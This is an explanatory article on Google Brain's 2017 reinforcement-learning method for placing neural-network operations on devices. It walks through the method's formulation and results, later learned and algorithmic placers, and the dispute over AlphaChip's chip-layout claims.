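# Google Brain's 2017 device placement system and the work that followed from it

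## The device placement problem and the 2017 learning method

Device placement is the task of deciding which processor runs which part of a neural network. In 2017 most practitioners did this by hand. In *Device Placement Optimization with Reinforcement Learning*, Mirhoseini, Pham and colleagues (2017) used a second neural network to propose placements, timed each placement on real hardware, and used the timings to train that second network. All ten authors worked at Google, nine of them in Google Brain, the company's deep-learning research group, and they presented the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Sydney that August. The learned placements ran faster than hand-designed ones for a translation network and an image-recognition network.

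The system worked on programs written in TensorFlow, a library for building and running neural networks that Google had released in November 2015. TensorFlow represents a network's computation as a computational graph. Each node is an operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and each edge carries an array of numbers (a tensor) from the operation that produces it to one that needs it. These graphs can be large, and Abadi, Agarwal and colleagues (2015), in *TensorFlow*, counted over 36,000 nodes in one image-recognition network. A placement assigns each node to the device that will run it, usually a CPU, which is a computer's general-purpose processor, or a GPU, a chip that does many calculations at once and runs most neural-network operations far faster.

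### Why engineers split networks across devices

Some networks did not fit in the memory of one GPU, and others fitted but trained too slowly. The translation network in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) was too slow on one GPU, where it processed about 1,700 words per second. It used four layers of LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of network that reads a sequence one element at a time and carries an internal state forward. The researchers put each layer on its own GPU and split the last stage, a softmax that turns scores into probabilities over an 80,000-word vocabulary, across four more. Speed rose to 6,300 words per second, but training still took about ten days.

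So eight GPUs gave 3.7 times the speed of one. Some shortfall from an eightfold speedup is hard to avoid in this arrangement, because a layer cannot start on a word until the layer below has finished with it and the result has been copied to the next GPU. Where an edge in the graph crosses from one device to another, TensorFlow replaces it with a "send" node on the first device and a "receive" node on the second. Spreading operations across devices lets more of them run at the same time, but it also adds copying, which in a bad placement can take longer than the time saved. If a network fits on one GPU and few of its operations can run in parallel, the fastest placement may use only that GPU.

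Device placement, as the 2017 team posed it, is a question about model parallelism, which splits one network across devices. The more common technique is data parallelism, in which every device holds a full copy of the network and processes different training examples. Jia, Zaharia and Aiken (2018) describe the trade-offs in *Beyond Data and Model Parallelism for Deep Neural Networks*. With data parallelism, the copies must synchronise their parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) after each round. This takes little communication for operations with few parameters, such as convolutions, but a lot for large matrix multiplications. Model parallelism needs no such synchronisation, but devices have to pass intermediate results to each other, and no single operation gets faster.

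### Placement by hand and by graph partitioning

Recurrent networks were usually split across GPUs with one layer on each. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes a network with eight encoder and eight decoder layers split this way, typically across eight GPUs in one machine. The team also used data parallelism, running around ten replicas of the network. Placing one layer on each GPU limited the network's design, because a bidirectional layer reads the sentence both forwards and backwards, and the layer above it must wait for both passes to end. If every encoder layer had been bidirectional, only two GPUs could have worked at once, so the team made only the bottom one bidirectional.

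Branching networks had no such simple rule. Inception-V3 is an image-recognition network whose blocks each contain several parallel branches, and practitioners commonly put all of it on one GPU when using small batches of images. Mirhoseini and colleagues found no existing multi-GPU version for batches of 32, so they made a baseline by hand, splitting the network into contiguous segments with roughly equal numbers of layers.

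Automatic methods also existed, but they needed a cost model, an estimate of how long each operation takes and how much data each edge carries. The placer that Abadi and colleagues described for TensorFlow simulated a run of the graph from its inputs onward and put each node on the device that would finish it soonest, counting the time to copy its inputs there. This greedy rule makes the best choice for the current node and ignores the effect on later ones. In the same paper, they wrote that they would like the system to learn placement instead, perhaps with a deep network and reinforcement learning. Two of them, Jeff Dean and Benoit Steiner, helped write the 2017 paper that put this idea into practice.

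Graph partitioning, the older approach, divides a graph into parts of similar weight while keeping the traffic between them low. Scotch, an open-source partitioning package, takes two weighted graphs as input (Pellegrini, 2008, *Scotch and libScotch 5.1 User's Guide*). One describes the program, with a computation weight on each node and a communication weight on each edge. The other describes the machine, with weights for the power of each processor and the overhead of using each link. The general problem is NP-complete, meaning no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time, so Scotch uses heuristics.

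Scotch's placements can only be as good as the weights it is given. Mirhoseini and colleagues argued that cost models for computational graphs take a lot of work to build and are almost never accurate. In *A Hierarchical Model for Device Placement*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2018), much of the same team, gave a more specific reason for Scotch's poor results. They used a shared cluster whose CPUs might be serving other jobs, so the true costs kept changing. The general claim about accuracy looks too strong, because Jia and colleagues built a simulator whose predicted running times stayed within 30% of the measured ones and ranked competing strategies for a given network in the right order. They did assume that each operation's running time varies little.

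Scotch also assumes that all processes exist side by side for the whole run, which better weights would not fix. Pellegrini calls this mapping and distinguishes it from scheduling, where processes have limited lifetimes and depend on one another. A training step is much more like scheduling, because most operations spend most of the step waiting for their inputs, and two GPUs with equal loads can still end up running one at a time.

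### Placement as a learning problem

A graph G has M operations, o₁ to o_M, to be placed on D devices. A placement P = {p₁, p₂, …, p_M} assigns each operation oᵢ a device number pᵢ between 1 and D, and r(P) is the time taken to execute the whole graph under that placement. The aim is to find the P with the smallest r(P). For a network in training, r(P) is the step time, which covers one forward pass (computing the output), one backward pass (computing how each parameter should change) and one parameter update.

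There are D^M possible placements, far too many to try. Supervised learning would need examples of graphs paired with their best placements, which nobody had. Gradient descent can't be applied directly to r(P) because a placement is a list of discrete choices, so step time has no gradient with respect to them.

Reinforcement learning does not need labelled examples or the gradient of the quantity being optimised. A policy, here a neural network, takes actions and receives a score, the reward, from an environment. Training makes actions that score well more likely. In *Placement Optimization with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Goldie and Mirhoseini call this a relaxation of the original problem, since one trains a policy whose placements score well on average instead of looking for the single best placement. They explain that the reward comes only after every operation has a device because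 timing a partial placement would be very difficult, if not impossible. They later described chip layout in the same terms.

The 2017 policy was a sequence-to-sequence model, the design Sutskever and colleagues had used for translation. It took a list of operations as input instead of words, and output a list of devices.

The system first turns each operation into an embedding, a vector of numbers made by joining three pieces end to end. The first is an encoding of the operation's type, such as matrix multiplication or convolution, that is adjusted during training. The second lists the sizes of the operation's outputs, padded with zeros to a fixed length. The third marks which operations feed directly into the operation or take its output.

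An LSTM, the encoder, reads these embeddings in order and produces one internal state per operation. A second LSTM, the decoder, then takes one step per operation. At step i it uses attention, a mechanism that weights the encoder's states by their relevance to the current step, and computes a probability for each device. During training the system draws the device at random from those probabilities. The chosen device has an embedding of its own, which goes into the next step, so later choices can depend on earlier ones. The probability of a complete placement is the product of the step probabilities, as Bengio, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Device Placement Optimization with Reinforcement Learning*, Google's patent application for the method, spell out:

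p(P | G; θ) = p(p₁ | G; θ) × p(p₂ | p₁, G; θ) × … × p(p_M | p₁, …, p_{M−1}, G; θ)

Here θ stands for all the policy's parameters. The input doesn't include GPU speed, memory size or link bandwidth, so apart from the number of devices, the policy can learn about the hardware only from the timings.

### The reward and the gradient

The score for a placement is R(P) = √r(P), the square root of the measured step time. Lower is better, so training minimises it. (The later papers put a minus sign in front and maximise, which comes to the same thing.)

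Mirhoseini and colleagues gave two reasons for not using r(P) itself. Early in training, the policy samples many bad placements, whose times are noisy and give misleading signals. Late in training, the sampled placements resemble one another, and their times differ too little to learn from. Taking the square root clearly helps with the first problem, because it compresses the range of slow times. It helps with the second only in relative terms, because it shrinks the gap between 4.0 and 4.1 seconds to about 0.025 but shrinks the gaps between slow placements by a larger factor. The stronger argument for the square root is that it gave better placements than either the plain time or its logarithm in Mirhoseini and colleagues' 2018 experiments.

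The quantity to minimise is the average score over placements drawn from the policy, J(θ) = E[√r(P)]. Its gradient, the direction in parameter space in which J rises fastest, follows from the identity ∇p = p ∇log p:

∇J(θ) = Σ √r(P) ∇p(P | G; θ) = Σ p(P | G; θ) √r(P) ∇log p(P | G; θ)

Both sums run over all placements. The second is an average weighted by the policy's own probabilities, so a handful of samples can estimate it, and the only thing anyone needs to know about r is its measured value for those samples. This is the REINFORCE rule, the basic form of policy gradient. With K sampled placements P₁ to P_K the estimate is

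∇J(θ) ≈ (1/K) Σ (√r(Pᵢ) − B) ∇log p(Pᵢ | G; θ)

The baseline B is a moving average of recent scores. Subtracting it makes the gradient estimate less noisy. If B does not depend on the placement being scored, subtracting it does not change the expected gradient, because the probabilities always sum to one and ∇log p therefore averages to zero.

Suppose the policy samples four placements with step times of 4, 9, 16 and 25 seconds. Their scores are 2, 3, 4 and 5, and with B = 3.5 the differences are −1.5, −0.5, +0.5 and +1.5. Because the aim is to minimise J, the update moves against the gradient, pushing up the probability of the 4-second and 9-second placements and pushing down the other two. The 4-second placement gets three times the weight of the 9-second one. Without B, all four scores would be positive, so the update would push down the probability of every sampled placement, with more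 force on the slower ones. If the slowest placement took 100 seconds instead of 25, its time would quadruple but its score would only double, to 10.

The method assigns a single reward to the whole placement, so if 200 decisions were sensible and one was terrible, all 201 get the same reward. The bad decision stands out only over many samples, which is a large part of why the method needs so many trials.

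### Co-location groups

A decoder that takes one step per operation cannot handle 30,000 operations, because over sequences that long an LSTM's gradients tend to vanish or explode, and memory runs out. In slides also titled *Device Placement Optimization with Reinforcement Learning*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2017) put the practical limit at a few hundred steps.

The team therefore combined operations into co-location groups, and the policy placed each group on a single device. They started from TensorFlow's default groups, which, for instance, keep an operation's outputs with its gradients. If an operation's output went to only one other operation, they merged the two operations' groups, and they repeated this until nothing more would merge. Finally, they applied rules specific to each type of network, making every LSTM cell, embedding lookup, attention step and softmax step a group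 in the two recurrent networks, and every branch a group in Inception-V3.

| Network | Task | Operations | Groups | Placements on five devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNNLM | language modelling | 8,943 | 188 | 5^188, about 10^131 |
| NMT | translation | 22,097 | 280 | 5^280, about 10^196 |
| Inception-V3 | image recognition | 31,180 | 83 | 5^83, about 10^58 |

The five devices are one CPU and four GPUs. Even the smallest of these spaces is too large to search exhaustively, but grouping makes them much smaller. Inception-V3 would have had about 10^21,794 placements without it.

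The policy could only find placements that the grouping allowed. The team unrolled the recurrent networks over as many as 40 positions in a sentence and used finer groups than the human rule of one layer per GPU, so the policy could place two cells of the same layer on different GPUs. For Inception-V3 the groups were coarse, and the policy could not split a branch across two devices. In both cases a person who knew the network had to write the grouping rules, so the method was only partly automatic. The 2018 system learned the groups instead.

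### Running the search

Many placements cannot run, for example because they put a huge LSTM on one GPU and exceed its memory. Mirhoseini and colleagues gave every failure a large fixed score, the "failing signal", which they set by hand for each graph. They also started B at that value, so at first a failed placement counts as average and any placement that runs counts as better than average. They found that this made the policy explore more. Goldie and Mirhoseini later pointed out that a fixed penalty doesn't show how close a failed placement came to fitting. If every early sample fails, the policy has nothing to learn from.

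Some failures had nothing to do with the placement. On a shared cluster, a good placement would occasionally crash, perhaps because of the state of the machine. Late in training, when B has fallen to the level of good placements, a single such crash produces a huge difference from B, and the resulting update can move the policy away from a good solution. After 5,000 steps, the system therefore updated only on placements that ran.

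The timings came from real runs on machines with one 18-core Intel Haswell CPU and either two or four Nvidia Tesla K80 GPUs. Up to 20 controllers sampled placements from the current policy, and each sent one placement to each of its 4 or 8 workers. The number of workers per controller is the K in the gradient estimate. Each worker ran its placement for ten steps, discarded the first, which tends to be slow in TensorFlow, and reported the average time of the rest. Once all its workers had reported, a controller updated the shared policy parameters without waiting for the other controllers. Each controller kept its own B because the same placement could run at different speeds on different machines.

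A search took between 12 and 27 hours. Each worker runs the real network, so it needs its own full set of GPUs. According to Jia and colleagues, the hardware was 160 machines with four GPUs each, which matches 20 controllers with 8 workers each. At that size, a 12-hour search uses 7,680 GPU-hours.

This training produced a placement for only one graph on one type of machine. In *Placeto*, Addanki, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2019) observed that the training is really a search for one graph's placement and that nothing learned carries over to the next graph. Bengio and colleagues even allow for ignoring the finished policy and keeping the best placement found during training. Learning fails to transfer partly because the embeddings identify an operation's neighbours by their positions in that graph's own list, and the 17th operation in another network's list is a different one. Goldie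 and Mirhoseini agreed that this representation worked when they trained a policy from scratch for each graph but could not transfer. The policy is also tied to the particular GPUs used in training, because their timings are its only evidence about the hardware.

Whether the search was worthwhile therefore depended on how long the placed network would run afterward. Addanki and colleagues accepted the overhead for a stable model trained on a lot of data. For a researcher who changes the network every day, the result of a search that takes 12 hours or more is soon out of date.

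## How the 2017 placements performed and how later methods compare

Mirhoseini and colleagues tested their 2017 system on three networks, each with two and four GPUs available. In three of these six settings, the learned placement beat every alternative. In the other three, the policy put the whole network on one GPU, a placement that doesn't require a search. The table gives step times in seconds.

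| Network | GPUs available | One GPU | Expert | Scotch | Learned | Time saved over best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNNLM | 2 | 1.57 | 3.81 | 13.43 | 1.57 | 0% |
| RNNLM | 4 | 1.57 | 4.46 | 11.52 | 1.57 | 0% |
| NMT | 2 | out of memory | 4.99 | 14.19 | 4.04 | 19.0% |
| NMT | 4 | out of memory | 4.73 | 11.23 | 3.92 | 17.1% |
| Inception-V3 | 2 | 4.60 | 11.22 | 25.24 | 4.60 | 0% |
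| Inception-V3 | 4 | 4.60 | 10.65 | 23.41 | 3.85 | 16.3% |

The paper describes the RNNLM placement as more than twice as fast as the best published human design. The placement does beat the expert's split across GPUs by that margin, but it is no faster than running the model on a single GPU. Still, the policy had to learn from timings alone that the extra GPUs didn't help.

Scotch's placements for both recurrent networks ran slower than a single CPU, which needed 6.89 seconds for RNNLM and 10.72 for NMT, so beating Scotch is weak evidence of a good placement. The meaningful comparisons are with the expert's placement on NMT and with one GPU on Inception-V3. Critics of Google's later chip-layout method raised a similar objection about the methods it was compared against.

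The 2017 paper's percentages mix two measures. The 23.5% gain it reports for NMT on two GPUs is an increase in speed (4.99 / 4.04 = 1.235). The time saved is 19.0% (0.95 / 4.99), and the team's 2018 paper gives the result in that form. The 27.8% gain that the 2017 paper reports for full training runs is time saved, equivalent to a 38.5% increase in speed.

Those full runs trained NMT on English–German translation for 200,000 steps on four GPUs, averaged over four repeats. The expert placement took 229.57 hours and the learned one 165.73. This gain is larger than the 17.1% in the table, and Mirhoseini and colleagues attribute the difference to overheads in how the search measures time. An equal overhead on both placements can't fully explain it, though. Dividing hours by steps gives 4.13 seconds per step for the expert placement and 2.98 for the learned one, so they ran 0.60 and 0.94 seconds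 per step faster outside the search. The expert placement may also have changed. In the single-step test, the attention and softmax stages shared a GPU with the top LSTM layer, but the paper describes each as having its own GPU in the full runs.

The team trained Inception-V3 to 72% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition dataset, and compared the learned placement with data parallelism, which practitioners used for this network. In the synchronous version, each GPU processes 32 images and waits for the others before updating the model. Training was 19.7% faster with the learned placement than with this version, but the paper doesn't report training times in hours, so it is unclear what the 19.7% measures. An asynchronous version, in which GPUs don't wait for each other, had shorter steps, but the model improved less with each one, and the learned placement eventually overtook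 it.

Profiling showed that the policy found different solutions for the two networks. On NMT, it spread the work much more evenly over the GPUs than the expert did. The expert's split was reasonable for the forward pass alone but lopsided once the backward pass was included. The policy also moved the embedding lookups, which need little computation, to the CPU. On Inception-V3, the learned placement was less balanced than synchronous data parallelism but was faster because it copied less. It kept parameters on the same device as the operations that used them and copied between GPUs, while the data-parallel version sent everything through the slower link to the CPU.

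The team also enlarged both recurrent networks until a single layer no longer fit on a GPU, so the expert's rule could not be used. After a series of failed placements, the policy found ones that worked, taking 33.46 seconds per step for RNNLM and 35.84 for NMT.

### Whether the search paid for itself

The learned placement saved about 64 hours per NMT training run on one four-GPU machine. For the search, the paper gives only maximum worker counts and a range of times. At the upper end, 160 workers running for 27 hours would use 4,320 machine-hours, about as many as the placement saves over 68 training runs. With 80 workers and 12 hours, the figure falls to about 15 runs. The NMT search may also have used fewer controllers, which would lower the figure further.

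Those runs must all share one graph. *Baechi* (Jeon, Cai and colleagues, 2023) points out that a developer trying out batch sizes would therefore need a new search for each one. Google researchers, including Goldie and Mirhoseini, also conceded in *GDP* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2019) that the compute for the policy search at times offset the gains from faster steps.

### Learned successors

In 2018 Mirhoseini and colleagues replaced the hand-written co-location rules with a second network, the "Grouper", which assigns each operation to one of 256 groups. A "Placer", much like the 2017 policy, then assigns each group to a device. The probability of sampling a grouping g and a list of devices d is p(g; θ_g) × p(d | g; θ_d), where θ_g and θ_d are the parameters of the Grouper and Placer. The policy gradient can therefore train both networks from the same measured step time.

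The system's placements cut step time by 60.6% compared with the expert's on two-layer NMT (from 2.13 to 0.84 seconds) and by 53.7% on the four-layer version. On eight-layer NMT its placement was 4.9% slower than the expert's, and on RNNLM and the image network ResNet it again used only one GPU. Learning the groups made a clear difference on four-layer NMT, where the best of ten attempts with random groups took 3.20 seconds per step, against 1.69 with learned groups.

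These figures can't be compared directly with the 2017 ones, because the GPUs and the TensorFlow version had changed. The expert placement of two-layer NMT took 4.99 seconds in the 2017 paper but 2.13 seconds in this one, on GPUs that the team described as slower. Software improvements apparently saved more time than the first learned placement had.

The search also used far less compute. One four-GPU worker, plus one GPU for the policy, took 2.5 hours (12.5 GPU-hours) to find a four-layer NMT placement with a step time of 1.94 seconds, down from 3.64 seconds for the expert's placement. The paper compares this with a saving of "265 GPU-hours" over one pass through a large English–French dataset, but the units are wrong. Saving 1.70 seconds on each of 562,500 steps gives 265 hours on a four-GPU machine, or about 1,060 GPU-hours. The paper therefore understates the saving. By these numbers,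 training would recover the GPU time spent on the search after about 6,600 steps.

There is poor evidence that the gains hold on other people's hardware. When Zhou and colleagues reran the hierarchical method on newer P100 GPUs, its placement for four-layer GNMT, Google's translation network, took 0.520 seconds per step, compared with 0.469 for the human experts' placement. It was also slower than the experts' on the eight-layer version, and reduced the step time by only 2% on the two-layer one. When Jeon and colleagues ran the method's released code on GNMT, the search took more than 12 hours and produced a placement much slower than the expert's, though they said they didn't know the original settings. They couldn't run the 2017 system because its code was proprietary.

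Addanki and colleagues at MIT tried to fix the two weaknesses that made the 2017 search slow and its results impossible to reuse. Their system, Placeto, starts from an arbitrary placement and visits each group of operations once, choosing a new device for it based on where all the others are currently placed. It can score each move by the change in running time, which makes it possible to identify one bad decision among 200 good ones. Scoring every move requires many more timings, which the team got from a simulator during training. The penalty for running out of memory also grows with the excess, so the policy can learn from how far a placement exceeded the limit.

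To make the policy transferable, Placeto describes a node by its surroundings instead of its position in a list. Each node starts with a vector x_v holding its running time, output size and current device. The system then repeatedly updates

x_v ← g( Σ f(x_u) )

where the sum runs over v's neighbours and f and g are small trained networks shared by all nodes. After several rounds the vector reflects a wider patch of the graph, and nothing in it depends on how anyone numbered the nodes.

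Placeto sampled 5,800 placements for Inception-V3 on four GPUs, compared with 35,800 for the released hierarchical code. This is the source of the paper's claim of up to 6.1 times fewer training steps. For NMT on four GPUs, Placeto needed more samples (94,000 against 51,700) but found a placement that cut step time by 16.5%. Its gains over expert placements were modest for Inception-V3, at 8% on two GPUs and 2% on four.

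In the transfer tests, a policy trained on half of a family of 32 graphs placed the other half almost as well as a policy trained on each graph separately, while the older method did little better than random placement. The families were narrow, though. One consisted of two-layer NMT models that differed in sentence length and batch size. Such a policy would suit a developer adjusting one network, but it is far from a general placer.

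Zhou and colleagues' system, GDP, trained one policy on vision, language and speech networks together and placed nodes individually rather than in groups. It could adapt to a graph left out of training in under 50 steps, which took less than a minute. When GDP was trained on each graph separately, its placements beat those of experts by 16% on average. The paper calls this a reduction in running time, but the figures in its table are ratios of speeds, so the time saved is nearer 14%.

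In *A Structure-Aware Framework for Learning Device Placements on Computation Graphs*, Duan, Kanakaris and colleagues (2024) learned the groups and the placement jointly for networks already trained and in use, on a machine with a CPU and a GPU. They report that this cut the running time of the language model BERT by 58.2% compared with using the CPU alone. Putting everything on the GPU already saves 56.5%, so the learned placement saves only about 0.1 milliseconds more per run. BERT would have to run nearly 28 million times to make up the 46 minutes the search took. The gain was larger on Inception-V3, where the learned placement saved 12.5% over the GPU alone.

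### Algorithms with a cost model

Several groups have built usable cost models for computational graphs and used them with ordinary search algorithms to find placements, although the case for learning in 2017 was based on the claim that such models are hardly ever accurate.

The most direct comparison with the 2017 method comes from FlexFlow, a system by Jia and colleagues. FlexFlow can place operations on different devices and can also split a single operation, for example by giving each GPU part of the batch. It can therefore use data parallelism, which the 2017 policy could not. It searches by making random changes to a strategy, guided by a simulator's estimate of the running time. On four K80 GPUs, Inception-V3 and NMT processed 3.4 to 3.8 times as much data per second with FlexFlow's strategies as with the 2017 placements. FlexFlow found these strategies in 14 to 40 seconds on one machine.

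Jia and colleagues had no public implementation of the 2017 system to run, so they used the step times reported in its paper. They attribute the gap to FlexFlow's larger search space, but part of it may come from FlexFlow's faster software. For Inception-V3, much of the benefit may come from data parallelism, since FlexFlow's best strategy on four P100 GPUs saved only 12% over data parallelism alone. This is hard to reconcile with the 2017 finding that a learned placement trained Inception-V3 faster than synchronous data parallelism.

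Baechi, which Jeon and colleagues first published in 2020, keeps to the original problem of giving each operation one device. It measures every operation's running time and memory use, then applies scheduling rules from older computer science. One rule, "earliest task first", computes when operation j could start on device p:

max( free(p), max over inputs i of (sᵢ + kᵢ + cᵢⱼ xᵢₚ) )

Here free(p) is when device p finishes its current work, sᵢ and kᵢ are the start time and running time of an operation i that feeds j, and cᵢⱼ is the time to copy its output. The factor xᵢₚ is 0 if i is already on device p and 1 otherwise. Baechi repeatedly chooses the pair of operation and device that allows the earliest start, skipping devices without enough free memory. This is close to TensorFlow's greedy placer from 2015. A second rule uses linear programming to pick one successor of each operation that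 should preferably stay on the same device.

Jeon and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, both rules come within a constant factor of the best possible step time. The classical versions, which ignore memory limits, have worst-case factors of about 3 and 7/3 when no copy takes longer than the shortest operation. These guarantees are loose, so the measurements matter more. On GNMT, the speeds of Baechi's placements ranged from 6.2% above the expert's to 6.2% below, and the slowest took 6.6% longer per step. For Inception-V3 in TensorFlow, both rules placed the whole model on a single GPU, as the expert did.

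Baechi took between 1 and 48 seconds to produce a placement, which Jeon and colleagues report is 654 to 206,000 times faster than learned methods. They calculated the learned methods' times instead of measuring them, multiplying the number of placements that Addanki and colleagues had reported by the fastest final step time. This gives 11 hours 50 minutes for the hierarchical model on Inception-V3. The calculation assumes that one machine ran the placements in sequence and that Placeto used real runs, although it had trained on a simulator. Baechi's times also leave out 10 to 14 seconds of profiling. Adding that cuts the lowest ratio from 654 to about 300, which is still a large advantage for a developer waiting to start a run.

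Neither Baechi rule looks for the best possible placement. Tarnawski, Phanishayee and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Algorithms for Device Placement of DNN Graph Operators*, showed that for pipelined execution one can find it exactly, given a cost model. In a pipeline each device holds one part of the network and works on a different batch at the same moment, so the busiest device sets the pace. The task is then to minimise the largest load on any device. For identical accelerators their dynamic program fills in

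best(I, k) = min over I′ ⊆ I of max( best(I′, k − 1), load(I \ I′) )

I is a set of operations that includes everything its members depend on, and best(I, k) is the smallest maximum load when k devices share it. For each smaller set I′ of the same kind within I, the program gives the last device I \ I′ and looks up the best split of I′ among the other devices. A graph can have exponentially many such sets, but real networks branch little enough to keep the number manageable. ResNet50 had 242 and Inception-V3 had 36,596, and the program took between a second and an hour to solve them.

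An alternative formulation, using integer programming, also lets one device hold several separate pieces of the network. By the cost model's estimates, these splits averaged 1.46 times the throughput of expert splits, which saves roughly 32% of the time. Scotch, which had performed badly in 2017, beat the expert splits in all eight comparisons on layer-level graphs. On GNMT training, it saved 22% of the time the expert split took, while the best split saved 35%. Scotch assumes that all the devices are busy at once, which is true of a pipeline but not of an ordinary training step. This mismatch probably contributed as much to its poor results in 2017 as inaccurate cost estimates did.

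### Planning for large language models

Engineers now train large language models on hundreds or thousands of processors by cutting the stack of layers into pipeline stages, dividing the large matrix multiplications inside each layer (tensor parallelism), and running copies of the whole arrangement on different data. *NEST* (Wang, Venkata and colleagues, 2026) uses dynamic programming to choose how to combine these kinds of splitting, and its recurrence has the same form as that of Tarnawski and colleagues.

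NEST also accounts for the network between the processors. Links inside one machine can be many times faster than links between racks, so the time a stage takes depends on where its neighbours are. NEST works backwards from the last layer, so it reaches each stage before the preceding one has been placed. It computes the stage's time for each of a few possible distances between the two, such as the same machine, the same rack or further away, and picks among them once it has placed the preceding stage. It also checks memory during the search instead of afterwards, rejecting plans that exceed a device's capacity.

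NEST took between 3 minutes and 1.5 hours to plan for clusters of up to 1,024 accelerators. Its plans averaged 1.59 times the throughput of manual plans, a 37% reduction in time, and 1.19 times that of an earlier dynamic-programming planner that ignores the network. These averages come from modelled clusters. Wang and colleagues tested NEST on real hardware with only 8 and 16 V100 GPUs, comparing it with Alpa, a planner that times operations on the full cluster. NEST came within 7% of Alpa's throughput on 8 GPUs and reached 1.8 times its throughput on 16.

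These choices are much more regular than those the 2017 policy faced. NEST's plan for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 512 accelerators has 16 pipeline stages, 8 copies of the model and 4-way splits within layers. Because the layers are nearly identical, the planner can measure a few and reuse the measurements. Wang and colleagues cite the 2017 paper as an early automated method, but they compare NEST only with manual plans, random search and three other algorithmic planners.

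## From placing operations to placing chip components: AlphaChip and its critics

By 2020 some of the people behind the 2017 system were applying the same idea to chip layout. In their paper on placement optimisation that year, Goldie and Mirhoseini treated a TensorFlow graph and a circuit as two cases of one problem. Each has nodes v₁ to v_N that must be assigned to a limited set of locations l₁ to l_M to maximise a reward within certain constraints. The locations are processors for a TensorFlow graph and cells of a grid drawn over the chip for a circuit. A policy gradient can train a policy for either.

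*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021), published in *Nature*, described the method that Google named AlphaChip in 2024. Mirhoseini, Quoc Le and Jeff Dean had also worked on the 2017 system. Unlike that system, AlphaChip places components one at a time, learns from an estimate of quality instead of a measured running time, and trains on earlier designs before it is used on a new one. Researchers inside and outside Google have disputed since 2022 whether it beats older methods.

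### Macro placement and the proxy cost

Designers divide a chip into dozens of blocks, such as a memory controller or a computing core. A block's netlist lists its components and the connections between them. Most components are standard cells, small logic gates that can number in the millions. The others are macros, large rectangles of fixed shape that usually hold memory, and one block can contain a few hundred of them. Macro placement means choosing where in the block the macros go. Software then fits the standard cells into the remaining space and routes the wires. Long wires delay signals and use more power, and if too many wires cross the same area, some may not fit.

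Mirhoseini and colleagues describe engineers reworking one layout for months, waiting up to 72 hours each time for commercial design software to evaluate it. A policy needs tens of thousands of scored examples, so the team could not measure every sampled layout as the 2017 system had measured every step time. They trained on a proxy cost instead, a quick estimate of layout quality. The reward for a placement p of a netlist g is the proxy cost with a minus sign:

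R(p, g) = −Wirelength(p, g) − λ Congestion(p, g) − γ Density(p, g)

The team set both weights, λ and γ, to 0.01. The wirelength term is the sum, over all connections, of half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle around each connection's components. If a connection joins components at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 4), the rectangle is 3 by 4 and half its perimeter is 7. Congestion estimates how full of wires the most crowded tenth of the grid is, and density measures how tightly the components are packed. The formula does not measure whether signals arrive on time.

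### How AlphaChip learns to place macros

The system first groups the standard cells into a few thousand clusters with hMETIS, a graph-partitioning program. The policy then places the macros, largest first. For each macro, it outputs a probability for every cell of the grid, which had about 30 rows and 30 columns on average. A mask rules out cells where the macro would overlap another or make the area too dense, so the policy wastes fewer samples on impossible layouts than the 2017 policy did. After all the macros are placed, a simple physical model positions the clusters by treating the connections as springs that pull them into place. The system computes the proxy cost only after this step, then updates the policy using proximal policy optimisation, a later form of policy gradient that limits how far one update can move the policy.

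Goldie and Mirhoseini had pointed out that chip placement allows partial rewards, because wirelength can be measured as each component is placed. AlphaChip still gets a reward of zero until it places the final macro, so a bad decision is as hard to single out as it was in 2017. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) credits AlphaChip as the first to treat macro placement as a reinforcement learning problem, but lists low sample efficiency as its weakness.

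To carry over what it learns to new designs, AlphaChip reads the netlist with a graph neural network, which describes each component by its surroundings, much as Placeto did for computational graphs. It repeats two updates:

e_ij ← fc(v_i, v_j, w_ij)

v_i ← mean of e_ij over all neighbours j

Here v_i is the vector for component i, e_ij is the vector for its connection to component j, w_ij is a trainable weight and fc is a small trained network. The team first trained this part to predict the proxy cost of 10,000 example placements, then built it into the policy.

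For the main results, the researchers pre-trained the policy for 48 hours on 20 blocks of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips designed for neural networks. They then fine-tuned it for at most six hours on each of five other TPU blocks. The paper's headline claim of layouts "in under six hours" includes only the fine-tuning time, which Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, called misleading in a critique (Markov (2024), *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*). Pre-training took 960 GPU-hours, while each fine-tuning run took at most 96. If Google used the policy on only the five test blocks, pre-training would triple the GPU-hours per block, but over hundreds of blocks it would add little to each.

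### The results in *Nature*

Mirhoseini and colleagues claimed that AlphaChip's layouts were "superior or comparable" to human ones in all key metrics, but their table shows a more mixed result. Compared with engineers' layouts for the previous TPU, AlphaChip's had shorter wires on three of the five blocks and used less power on three. The difference in wire length ranged from 6% shorter to 0.3% longer. The slowest signal missed its deadline by less on all five blocks, but the total amount by which signals missed their deadlines was larger on three.

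The team also compared AlphaChip with RePlAce, an academic program that models components as electric charges pushing each other apart. RePlAce ran in under an hour on one CPU and produced shorter wires on three blocks. But the team said three of RePlAce's five layouts were unusable because they broke timing or congestion limits.

Google has not released the TPU blocks, so nobody outside the company can check these numbers. The dispute has therefore turned on other circuits.

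### Were the comparison methods strong enough?

The *Nature* team also compared AlphaChip with simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that starts with a layout and makes random changes, such as swapping two macros. To avoid getting stuck, it initially accepts many changes that make the layout worse, then accepts fewer of them as it runs.

In 2022 Satrajit Chatterjee and other Google researchers, with outside co-authors, wrote an internal study arguing that the *Nature* team had used a weak version of simulated annealing. They added two kinds of move and gave it a better starting layout. According to Markov, their version typically beat AlphaChip on the same proxy cost in less time, on 20 TPU blocks and 17 public circuits. They also ran RePlAce on the full netlist, as its designers intended, whereas the *Nature* team had run it on the clustered netlist. RePlAce then beat AlphaChip by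 about 20% in estimated wirelength on the public circuits.

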